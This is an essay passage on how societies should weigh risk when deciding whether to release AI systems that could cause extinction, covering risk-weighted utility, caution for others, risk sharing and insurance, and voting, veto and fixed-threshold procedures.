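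The alternative is to follow Ann and Bob and choose A. Nobody can complain in advance, but the expected total can be much lower. If B gave 2 extra units in each position instead of 0.1, Ann and Bob would still prefer A, and society would get an expected total of 10 instead of 14.

Cibinel's earlier paper offers a solution based on the complaints people could make. On such a view, Ann getting 0.1 under B and Bob getting 0 under A need not be about equally bad. Ann could complain that society exposed her to a gamble she would have refused, whereas Bob got the gamble he wanted. So we can reasonably prefer A's bad result to B's, even though it involves slightly lower welfare.

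This means giving up welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters when we compare outcomes. Cibinel gives another example to show why someone might do so. One medicine will cure one of two patients, and a coin toss determines which. Another will partly cure both. Respecting the patients' preferences means choosing the first medicine if both are bold and the second if both are cautious. Each medicine has the same possible welfare levels whether the patients are bold or cautious, so if we also want our choice to follow from how good the outcomes are, something other than welfare must affect how good they are.

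Rejecting welfarism also has a drawback. Cibinel proves that, under some further assumptions, theories that respect people's preferences in this way either fail to give welfare its proper importance or give some people priority because of their risk attitudes even when there is no risk, as in the division that gave Bob 9.3 units.

The complaints view is most convincing when people have actually accepted a gamble. Bob has a weak complaint if he loses a bet he asked for. If a government only guessed that someone like Bob would have accepted the bet, it has a much weaker answer to his complaint.

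### Sharing a danger but not the gains

Extinction would leave Ann and Bob in the same position. Suppose they would be as well off as each other in every outcome of two AI policies, and one policy is sure to turn out better than the other. That policy gives each of them more welfare whatever happens, so both prefer it however cautious or bold they are, and Blessenohl's dilemma can't arise.

Ann and Bob can still disagree about whether to release a system. A release that will bring either extinction or prosperity isn't certain to turn out better than the status quo, so Ann may oppose it and Bob may support it. This is an ordinary disagreement, and siding with either of them doesn't mean choosing something everyone dislikes.

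The dilemma returns if people share the danger but not the gains. Suppose two ways of releasing a system both carry a 2% risk of extinction, which gives everyone a welfare of 0. If humanity survives, the first divides the benefits as act A does, and the second as act B does. Ann now values the first at 4.8 and the second at 2.5, while Bob values them at 7.0 and 5.05. Both prefer the first, although the second has the same extinction risk and gives survivors a better pattern of welfare.

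If the gains can be transferred, society can avoid the problem by choosing B and letting Ann and Bob trade. Ann takes the certain 5.1 and Bob takes the chance of 10.1 or 0.1, and both prefer this to A. A government can arrange something like this with taxes or shares in AI companies, but probably not if the benefit is a cure for a disease that only one of them has.

### Choosing for people whose attitude nobody knows

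A government deciding about AI doesn't know most people's risk functions. Doctors face a similar problem with unconscious patients. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* gives an example in which one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The risky treatment shortens life by 1.8 years on average, so it is better for someone who maximises expected years. But for a patient with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the 10% chance of loss counts as 19%, so the risky treatment is as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain.

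*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk a doctor should use when choosing for a patient: any reasonable attitude, including the doctor's own; one particular attitude for everybody; or the patient's own attitude. Health economists often add up expected quality-adjusted years of life, which treats every patient as neutral about risk. Research on people's actual choices gives little guidance. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that people's decisions for others have little to do with what they think those others would choose.

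When we choose for someone else, Buchak thinks we should defer to their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. In one of her examples, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, whereas ice would leave moderate pain at worst. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

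Buchak defends caution as the default by comparing risk with ice cream. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for someone whose taste we don't know. But we don't have a good enough reason to impose a risk on someone just because most people would take it, since that person may belong to a sizeable minority that would refuse.

She thinks it is reasonable to give the worse half of the possibilities at most about five times as much weight as the better half. At that limit, *r*(½) = 1/6, and if the risk function is a power of *p*, the power is about 2.6. The regulators' cutoff for growth-only AI then falls from 4.9% to 1.9%, which is also the public's cutoff under expected utility. We therefore couldn't use a survey question about this release alone to distinguish a risk-weighting regulator from a member of the public with γ = 3.

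Buchak extends the default to future people, whose attitudes to risk we can't know. She concludes that climate policy should give far more weight to the worst possibilities than expected utility would.

Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should get extra weight, but thinks Buchak's default is too strict. It would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. It also seems too strict for a group, since a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to reject them.

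Pettigrew describes eight roped hikers who come to a dangerous slope. Five would continue and three would turn back, but the leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a fall would badly injure everyone. He suggests averaging the group's risk functions, with more weight on the cautious ones. (Dietrich's proposal also averages attitudes, but weights them equally.) Pettigrew adds the extra weight only when someone might suffer harm, so a traveller may choose a surprising holiday for a cautious friend if the worst result is still a good trip.

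### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew shows that a cautious default can be a reason against working harder to prevent extinction, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve it. He assumes that the value of a future is the total happiness in it minus the total suffering, and measures this in years of extremely happy life.

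| Future | Total welfare | Probability | Weight if *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Early extinction | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Under expected utility, the long happy future gets 100 times as much weight as the long miserable one, because it is 100 times as likely. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is then worth about a billion years of happy life. With the risk function *p*^1.5, the long miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the long happy one. Continued survival becomes a bad gamble, and a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity ranks higher than one that tries to prevent extinction.

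Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the longtermist's account of value or the view that only good outcomes matter, but he stays neutral about what to conclude.

The result depends heavily on how the risk function treats tiny probabilities. Raising 1 in 100,000 to the power 1.5 divides it by more than 300, while the weight on the chance of misery grows by only half. With a power of 1.4, the same model favours preventing extinction. Averaging risk functions, as Pettigrew suggests, can also reverse the result. If risk-neutral people get 1% of the weight and everyone else has *p*^1.5, preventing extinction is better, because even 1% of the ordinary expected value is enormous. Choices between treatments or holidays can't show how anyone weighs a 1 in 100,000 chance that humanity flourishes for a billion years.

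### People who may never exist

Mogensen objects to the argument at an earlier step. Society can combine caution with the interests of a group in two ways. It can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or it can use each person's risk function to evaluate that person's prospects and then add up the results. If everyone maximises expected welfare and the population is fixed, the order makes no difference. With any other risk function, the order can make a difference, as the lottery for Afryea and Beom-seok shows.

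If the reason for caution is respect for each person's attitude to risk, society should start by evaluating each person's prospects. But this method fails when a policy affects who will exist. To work out how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know their welfare in every outcome, and they have no welfare level in outcomes where they never exist.

Some philosophers reply that non-existence has a welfare of zero. Mogensen does not find this credible, because people who don't exist have no level of welfare, just as they have no height or weight. Society could instead count only people who will exist whatever happens, but that leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future.

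A more promising idea is to work out each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, add them up, and then apply the risk function across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this with three equally likely states and *r*(*p*) = *p*². In gamble G, total welfare is 4 in one state and 10 in each of the other two, and each state has a different population. G is worth 4 + (4/9) × 6, or about 6.67. Gamble H is the same, except that the third state also includes an extra person, Csaba, whose welfare is 1.

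This ought to make H at least as good as G. But Csaba already exists in the second state, so the second and third states now have the same population, and the method treats them as a gamble for the people in it. Afryea gets 10 in one of these states and 0 in the other, which is worth 2.5 to her. The same is true of Beom-seok, and Csaba's prospects are worth 0.25. The total for this population is 5.25 instead of 10, and the value of the whole gamble falls to 4.56. Adding a life worth living makes the result much worse because the method applies caution within the population and again between populations.

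In a reply to an earlier draft, Pettigrew argued that society has to justify to the people affected only its choice of risk function. On his view, moral theory can settle how good each outcome is, and people's attitudes to risk then settle how cautious to be. He could then keep applying the risk function to total welfare, which is well defined even when the population varies. Mogensen answers that Afryea and Beom-seok would still have a complaint if society used the risk function they share and chose the gamble they both reject.

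That seems a good objection to basing the default on respect, but it doesn't show that caution about the future is wrong. Mogensen allows that we may have impersonal reasons to care about people who might never exist, separate from what we owe to anyone in particular. People alive today will have existed whether or not an AI system causes extinction, so a government can still ask what risk each of them would accept. For people not yet born, it must decide how much their possible lives matter and how cautious to be about losing them, and it can't settle either question by guessing what they would have chosen.

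## Risks that can be divided and risks that everyone shares

Ann and Bob could escape Blessenohl's dilemma by trading when the gains were transferable. If a group can divide its losses as well as its gains, its members can have very different attitudes to risk and still agree on what to do. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson studied when such a group behaves like a single person. He used the word "syndicate" for a group of people who must make one decision under uncertainty and will share the payoff.

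### How three cautious people can accept a gamble

Risk tolerance measures how large a gamble over money someone will accept. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, interprets it as roughly the amount *r* at which a person doesn't mind whether they take an even chance of winning *r* or losing half of *r*. For example, someone who lives on $40,000 and has γ = 2 has a tolerance of $20,000, so they don't mind whether they take an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000.

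With a constant γ, tolerance rises as people get richer. The syndicate is easiest to analyse if each person's tolerance τ stays the same whatever they win or lose, which means that their utility function is exponential:

$$u(x)=-e^{-x/\tau}$$

Suppose three people have risk tolerances of 1, 3 and 6, and somebody offers them an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 5, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The table shows the certain payment each person would consider as good as the whole gamble, and the certain payment they would consider as good as a share of it.

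| Tolerance | Value of the whole gamble | Share | Gain or loss from the share | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 | 10% | +2 or −0.5 | +0.11 |
| 3 | −2.9 | 30% | +6 or −1.5 | +0.34 |
| 6 | −0.9 | 60% | +12 or −3 | +0.69 |

Each of the three people would refuse the gamble alone, but all of them gain by splitting it 10/30/60. Their shares are worth about 1.1 in total, the same as the whole gamble would be worth to one person whose risk tolerance equaled their combined tolerance of 10.

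This works because a person who holds only a tenth of a gamble can accept one ten times as large as they would take on alone. Someone with tolerance τ and a share *s* wants the group to act as if its tolerance were τ/*s*, which is 10 for all three people here. Smith proves that if a company respects its shareholders' unanimous preferences, its tolerance must lie between their lowest and highest values of τ/*s*.

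If the three people split the gamble equally instead, the figures are 3, 9 and 18. The most cautious person would pay almost 1 to get out of the deal, while the other two still want it. Their attitudes to risk are the same as before, so the disagreement comes from dividing the gamble badly.

The group doesn't need to settle Harsanyi's weights before it decides. For any positive weights, the division that maximises the weighted sum of utilities gives person *i*

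$$x_i=\frac{\tau_i}{T}X+k_i$$

where *X* is the group's total gain or loss, *T* is the sum of the tolerances, and the *k*ᵢ are fixed payments between members that add up to zero. The weights affect only these payments. Whatever they are, the group ranks gambles as one person with tolerance *T* would. In the three-group example, by contrast, changing the weights moved the social cutoff from 2.3% to 16.9%.

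Members still have to bargain over the fixed payments. As *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) explains, the economist Karl Borch found in 1962 that insurers can share their pooled losses efficiently in infinitely many ways, and efficiency alone doesn't determine which one they should choose.

### When the group stops behaving like one person

The weights matter again if people's risk tolerance changes with wealth at different rates. People who all have the same γ can still act as one person with that γ. But if developers have γ = 1.01 and the public has γ = 3, the group will take larger gambles when developers own more of the wealth.

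Members with different beliefs can sometimes act as one person too. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, found formulas for the special case of exponential utility, where the group's probabilities are a geometric average of its members', weighted by their risk tolerances. In *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017), a teaching case, Alice expects an investment to return 50 on average and has a risk tolerance of 125, while Ralph expects 60 and has a tolerance of 500. They agree about the spread of possible returns. Their partnership should act as if it expected 58.

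This weighting makes sense for partners who can also bet against each other, because Ralph will take the larger side of any bet. It would be a poor way to estimate the danger from AI, since being willing to gamble more money doesn't make Ralph a better forecaster. (Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result for people with different beliefs. Dividing the payoff in fixed proportions, plus fixed payments, is enough for the group to act as one person, but isn't always necessary.)

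Everyone must also dislike risk. Members who enjoy risk keep taking on more until they reach some outside limit, according to *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024). And if members care whether the division is fair, as in the model in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981), their preferences also depend on what others receive. Someone might refuse a profitable 10% share because another member gets 60%.

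### Insuring against harms that money can repair

Many possible harms from AI meet these conditions fairly well. Suppose a thousand companies use AI agents to manage their records, and each has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs $10 million. If the faults are independent, the companies can pool their losses. The total averages $100 million a year and is nearly always below $200 million, so each company replaces a small chance of losing $10 million with a yearly payment of around $100,000.

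In an efficient pool, what each member ends up with depends on the total loss, not on whose records the fault destroyed. Economists call this the mutuality principle. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, notes that it is relevant to the economic effects of pandemics, which hit many people at once.

The same problem can arise with AI. If all thousand companies use the same model, one fault could affect them all. Each company still has a 1% chance of losing $10 million, but the pool now has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Each company's share would be $10 million, the same amount it would have lost without insurance. The companies can reduce their risk only by finding outsiders to take some of it or by using different models.

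Liability law can make a developer pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people, but a developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $5 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the profit. But the company can lose only about $100 billion, so its own expected loss is about $1 billion and the release looks profitable. A law requiring full insurance in advance would correct this if insurers could cover $1 trillion, because the premium would be at least $10 billion.

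### Why extinction can't be insured

After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive money. People also can't divide the risk beforehand. When someone joins a syndicate, they take a share of the loss and leave less for everyone else. With extinction, each additional person bears the whole loss, so people's risk tolerances can't be added together.

People can still redistribute money if humanity survives, so developers could offer the public a larger share of the gains in return for accepting the risk. In the three-group example, however, no sum would win the public's consent to a 3% risk, because at γ = 3 even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 2.6%. The offer could work if the risk were 2.2%, or if the release also lengthened people's lives.

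Pratt and Zeckhauser study syndicates that need every member's consent to depart from the status quo. This rule is practical when a reluctant member can take a smaller share or a payment. With a risk of extinction, someone may refuse every possible payment, and then society again has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

### Scattered deaths and a shared death

Jones's planner considers a 10% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case. Jones concedes that treating the two risks differently could lower his cutoffs.

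The most obvious difference between scattered deaths and extinction is that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. After scattered deaths, about seven billion survivors could have children and rebuild.

Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason to expect people to fear the shared risk more. They cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who found that natural selection favours more aversion to risks that hit a whole population than to equally large individual risks. Suppose each animal in a large population has an even chance of leaving four offspring or one. If their luck is independent, the population grows 2.5-fold in each generation. If the weather gives all of them four or all of them one, the population typically only doubles in each generation, because one good and one bad generation together multiply it by four. A disaster that kills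 every animal at once ends the population, whereas survivors' offspring can replace animals that die separately.

This may explain why people fear extinction, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified, because nobody has a duty to maximise their number of descendants.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight on extinction would simply raise the discount rate, and they already try several rates. This approach works for a danger that continues year after year, but not for a single gamble. In their results for γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable immediate risk from 0.22% to 0.28%, whereas extra weight on extinction should reduce it. A more direct method is to give extinction a lower utility. If success has a utility of 1 and a person's own death 0, lowering the utility of extinction from 0 to −1 halves the person's cutoff.

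There is also a good argument for treating the two risks alike. Suppose people care only about their own survival, and a government chooses the certain death of 10% of people over a 9.9% chance that everyone dies, because it is averse to catastrophes. Its choice raises every person's risk of death, against everyone's wishes, and causes eight million more deaths on average. It would also leave billions of survivors in mourning.

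Jones treats extinction as equivalent to a person's own death because the utility function includes only that person's consumption and survival. But people care about more than that, and someone can consider extinction much worse than their own death and still maximise expected utility.

### What would explain refusing a 1% risk?

About half of the SARA survey's respondents refused an offer that included 20 more years of life but carried a 1% risk of catastrophe. If we take the catastrophe to be everyone's death, someone with 40 years left would have 0.99 × 60, or 59.4, expected years after accepting, so refusing gives up 19.4 expected years.

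One explanation is that they place almost no value on the added years. The refusal is justified only if 20 extra years add no more than about 1% to the value of the 40 they already have. On Bostrom's curve, which has a power of 0.74, the extra years add 35%. A power of about 0.025 would be low enough to justify refusing, but someone with that utility function would rather lose half of their remaining 40 years for certain than take a 2% risk of dying today. Extreme impatience is a more believable explanation. Someone who discounts future years at more than about 11% a year would also refuse.

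Another explanation is that the respondent gives extinction a special weight. If they value each year of their own life equally, they must consider extinction at least as bad as losing 1,980 of those years, or about 50 times as bad as their own death. That isn't unreasonable for an event that kills eight billion people. But concern for other people's lifespans can't explain the refusal, because those people would also get 20 more years, so counting them raises the expected gain along with the possible loss. The respondent must care about something that extinction would destroy but the offer wouldn't improve much, such as future generations, especially if those generations could get the same medical advances later without the gamble.

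Respondents may also not believe the offer. If they doubt only one part of it, refusing makes sense only if they think the 20 extra years have less than about a 2% chance of arriving, or that the true risk of extinction is above 33% rather than 1%. Milder doubts about both parts can also justify refusing. With a 10% chance of getting the extra years and a 5% risk of extinction, accepting leaves an average of 39.9 years, slightly less than the 40 the person already has.

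A survey could help separate these explanations by offering the same benefits in return for a lottery that kills a random 1% of people. Someone who would accept the lottery but not a 1% chance of extinction probably gives extinction special weight. If someone refused both, their reasons would be harder to interpret, because the lottery is certain to kill 80 million people and many would object to that whatever the benefit.

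### Equal chances

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that a sum of utilities ignores fairness. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and each has a utility of 4 if they recover and 0 if they stay ill. A society that adds up utilities is indifferent between giving the dose to one patient outright and tossing a coin for it, because the total is 4 in every case. Diamond thought the coin toss was better. But under the independence axiom, a society that is indifferent about which patient gets the dose must also be indifferent between choosing one outright and tossing a coin.

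Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, replies that if fair chances matter, losing a fair coin toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance. The utilities should reflect this difference, and once they do, society can prefer the coin toss without breaking any axiom. This seems easier to accept than the idea that a taste for gambling makes pain less bad, because whether society gave someone a fair chance is a fact about how it treated them.

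Fleurbaey shows that society gets strange results if it instead judges policies only by how equal people's expected utilities are. In his example, climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt people in the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than today's. But if nobody's expected utility falls, a society that considers only expected utilities must judge the change harmless.

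A lottery that kills one person in ten and a 10% chance of extinction both give everyone a 10% chance of dying. We can't tell from these individual chances alone whether a risk of everyone dying together is worse than scattered deaths.

### Fairness and catastrophe

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that distributing risk fairly can make catastrophes more likely. Suppose a government has enough protection to save one of two people. It can protect one completely and let the other die, or it can give each a 50% chance of survival. The average is one death either way. But if the two risks in the second option are independent, there is a 25% chance that both people die and a 25% chance that neither does. A government that wants to avoid two deaths therefore has a reason to protect only one person.

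This result depends on the risks being independent. The government could toss a coin to decide whom to protect, which gives each person a 50% chance of dying and still causes exactly one death. Carole Bernard and colleagues later confirmed that the conflict can disappear when people's risks are linked.

Often nobody knows how the risks are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a government that must protect three buildings from an earthquake. It can make two safe and leave the third certain to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of standing. If it protects them equally, then depending on the local geology, either exactly one building is certain to collapse, or there is a one-third chance that all three do and otherwise none do. Blanchet and colleagues generalize this example in Keeney's model. They prove that one way of dividing a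 fixed amount of protection is at least as equal as another if and only if it allows every probability distribution of total deaths that the other allows.

They then consider governments that take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Neither a government that looks only at the worst case nor one that dislikes risk in the number of deaths ever strictly prefers more equal protection. But the governments in this model care only about the total number of deaths. Someone who thinks abandoning one building's residents is wrong in itself can accept the theorem and still choose equal protection, though they can't defend that choice as caution about the total.

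These results matter more for ordinary AI accidents than for extinction, which already threatens everyone equally. A government could test a dangerous system in one city first, which limits the damage but puts the whole risk on that city's residents. Using different AI systems in different hospitals may be better. If each system has the same chance of failing, every patient's risk stays the same, but one fault is less likely to affect all the hospitals at once.

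### Judging the final outcomes

Fleurbaey's own proposal is to look at how equal people are after the uncertainty resolves. For each possible outcome, society finds the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. It then averages these levels, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. One formula for the equal level is

$$e=\varphi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(u_i)\right)$$

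where φ is a curve that gives more weight to people who are badly off. Let φ be the square root. If one patient recovers and the other doesn't, their utilities of 4 and 0 are as good as 1 for each. Both of Diamond's options therefore have a value of 1. A drug that has an even chance of curing both patients or neither is worth 2, even though each patient has the same 50% chance as in the coin toss. Society prefers the risk they share because neither can end up worse off than the other.

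This reverses the usual instinct about scattered deaths and extinction. If life has a utility of 1 and death 0, the certain death of 10% of people has a value of 0.81, while a 10% chance of extinction has a value of 0.90. On this scale, the scattered deaths are as bad as a 19% chance of extinction.

Fleurbaey defends following people's own preferences when they all share the same fate, since such a population is like one person taking a risk. Adding up the square roots directly would make society more cautious than its members. It would prefer a certain utility of 1.1 for each patient to the drug that cures both or neither, although the drug gives each an expected utility of 2. He thinks that giving absolute priority to avoiding shared catastrophes appeals to us only because a catastrophe might threaten later generations, and he says his population can include them. But his model has a fixed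 number of people, so it can include future people who would suffer from a catastrophe but not people who would never exist because of one. It therefore leaves out the main reason for thinking extinction worse than scattered deaths.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, extend this approach to people with different attitudes to risk. They find that if the victims of a catastrophe would be worse off than people are today, society should pay more to prevent it than a sum of utilities implies, and less if they would still be better off. This is a sensible way to give priority to the worse off when a disaster leaves survivors. If society also maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions for outcomes in which everyone is equally well off. When a release leads to either equally shared prosperity or extinction,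 everyone is equally well off in both outcomes, so society still needs Harsanyi's missing weights.

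## Voting, vetoes and fixed risk limits

A society that never chooses Harsanyi's weights still has to decide which AI systems to release, and different procedures for deciding give it different attitudes to risk. In the three-group example, suppose everyone agrees on the chance of extinction and any group is allowed to release a system that brings faster growth. The developers will release it at any risk below 35%, so society's effective cutoff is 35%, whatever the regulators and the public want.

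| Procedure | Whose cutoff applies | Effective cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may release | developers | 35% |
| A majority of groups must agree to release | regulators | 4.9% |
| Every group must agree to release | public | 1.9% |
| A majority of people must agree to release | public | 1.9% |
| Every group must agree to forbid a release | developers | 35% |

Majority voting selects the median attitude to risk, as with single-crossing preferences. More generally, if a release needs the consent of *k* groups, the effective limit on risk is the *k*th highest of the groups' individual limits.

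The bottom row shows that vetoes don't always lead to more caution. If a release is legal until every group agrees to forbid it, the developers can veto a ban, and the cutoff goes back up to 35%. A country with no law on the subject is in much the same position, although nobody there chose a 35% cutoff.

Real voters might be stricter than the public in this example. About half of the SARA survey's respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe, so a majority vote could set a cutoff near 1%, even for a release with large benefits.

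### The same people, different gambles

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (*Strategy Science*) models how voting rules change a company's attitude to risk when members judge projects with some random error. It calculates how often the group would approve each project, then finds the utility function that would make a single person behave the same way. If every member must approve, this function stays close to the lowest of the members' utilities, which makes the group more averse to risk. If any one member can approve (a polyarchy), the function stays close to the highest, and the group seeks risk.

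In one example, two people consider a bet that either wins or loses 10. If both must approve, the group takes the bet only when the chance of winning is at least 73%. If one person's approval is enough, the threshold falls to 11%. The gap between the two thresholds widens in larger groups.

Given their own utility functions, the two members would require 25% and 58% if each decided alone, so both groups are more extreme than either member. This is partly because the method calculates the group's utility for each certain outcome before averaging over the bet. If the members voted on the bet itself, the group would require about 58% when both must approve and 25% when either can. The voting rule would then select one member's attitude, as in the table above.

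If a few political leaders and company heads decide about AI for everyone, as Growiec and Prettner expect, society's situation will resemble the table's top row. Competition between companies or countries could also push these leaders to take a gamble they would otherwise refuse.

Giving everyone a veto goes to the opposite extreme. In *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, Balter and Schweizer (2021) study a planner who makes one choice for people with different levels of risk aversion (γ), as in national defence, where everyone in a country gets the same protection. If the planner considers only the person who benefits least, the most risk-averse person becomes a dictator.

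Their alternative is to find the certain sum that each person considers as good as the gamble and combine these sums. If the planner averages the logarithms of the sums, society acts like someone with the average γ. In the three-group example, this average is about 2 if the groups have equal weight and nearly 3 if the public has 98% of the weight. The result applies to ordinary investment risks, not extinction, but it shows that a society can choose a compromise deliberately instead of leaving it to the voting rule.

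### The unilateralist's curse

When people's estimates of the danger differ, letting anyone act alone also gives the decision to whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that harmful projects then go ahead too often, even if everyone wants what is best for all.

Suppose ten developers all have the regulators' cutoff of 4.9%, and a new system has a true extinction risk of 10%. They would all refuse to release it if they knew the true risk. But their tests are imperfect, and each developer has a 10% chance of estimating the risk at below 4.9% and going ahead. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases the system is

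$$1-(1-p)^N=1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

With twenty developers, it is 88%. Nobody in this example is reckless, and the average estimate could be exactly right, but the most favourable of many estimates is usually too favourable. Auction winners often pay too much for the same reason.

The 65% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would either all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%.

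A developer who understands the unilateralist's curse should ask how good the release would look if all the others had examined it and refused. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, the uncertainty about a project's value beforehand equals the typical error in each person's estimate of it. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 times that error. If four people can act, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the error. Following this rule requires each person to know roughly how many others could act and to reason more carefully than most people do.

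Voting is simpler. If a release needed a majority of the ten developers, they would approve this one by mistake only about once in 7,000 cases. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance from 65% to 10%, because only one person's error would matter. (Bostrom and colleagues discuss this rule, but don't expect anyone to adopt it.)

They also ask who should vote. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among only those who have the means favours the project's supporters. This is a serious problem for AI, since someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has a good reason not to start a company that builds it. Letting everyone the project would affect vote removes this bias, but brings in many people who know little about the technology.

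One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. One failure they cite is that of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for "a spot of hunting". People could learn from even this bad case of acting alone, but nobody could learn from an AI system that killed everyone.

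### What vetoes cost

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. Suppose a system is safe enough that all ten developers would approve it if they knew the true risk, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If each has a veto, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block the release. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything on Earth wept for him, and one giantess refused.

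Approving a dangerous system is a more serious mistake than blocking a safe one, because people can reconsider a blocked release but can't reverse extinction. Delay can still do harm, since people may die of diseases that the system would have cured. Reconsidering also gives a dangerous system more chances to be approved. If a regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it at each review, and the developer submits it for ten independent reviews, the chance of at least one approval is about 65%.

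A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. A release with a 2% risk is just above the public's cutoff of 1.9%. In Jones's model, the public would consent if its consumption rose by a further 10% after the release. But it could demand much more, up to the point where the other groups would rather give up the release. Economists call this hold-up. If several groups have vetoes, each has a reason to wait until the others have agreed and then ask for the largest payment, so they may never reach a deal that would benefit everyone.

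Safety agreements have this problem too. If a treaty to slow AI development takes effect only when every country ratifies it, the last country to ratify can demand concessions from the others.

### Limits set in advance

Society could fix a maximum risk in advance instead of voting on each release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. AI companies more often use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a system can do certain things, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

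If a company has to set its limit before estimating the risk, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors to counter this. They also recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. Companies would mainly use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds.

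Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits, because a company that releases a dangerous system puts other people at risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have already taken over decisions that require democratic debate. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Starr recommended that nuclear power should impose no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. A single release with a 1.9% risk of extinction would use up 190 years of this allowance. (Khlaaf and Myers West themselves regard existential risk from AI as speculative, and object to companies using it to justify weaker standards.)

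Experts are less keen on leaving the decision to governments alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
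| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Nobody may deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |

The experts want a limit, but on average they are neutral about enforcing it strictly. They gave almost equal, lukewarm support to basing limits on expert opinion, on other industries' limits and on cost-benefit analysis. Schuett and colleagues note that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, since it did not include a direct question about whether they were appropriate.

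Regulators in other industries usually copy one another, according to Koessler and colleagues, but the highest yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people still ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A blog post also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some experts at a discussion during the AI Action Summit doubted that AI was well enough understood for limits like these. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

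### What companies commit to

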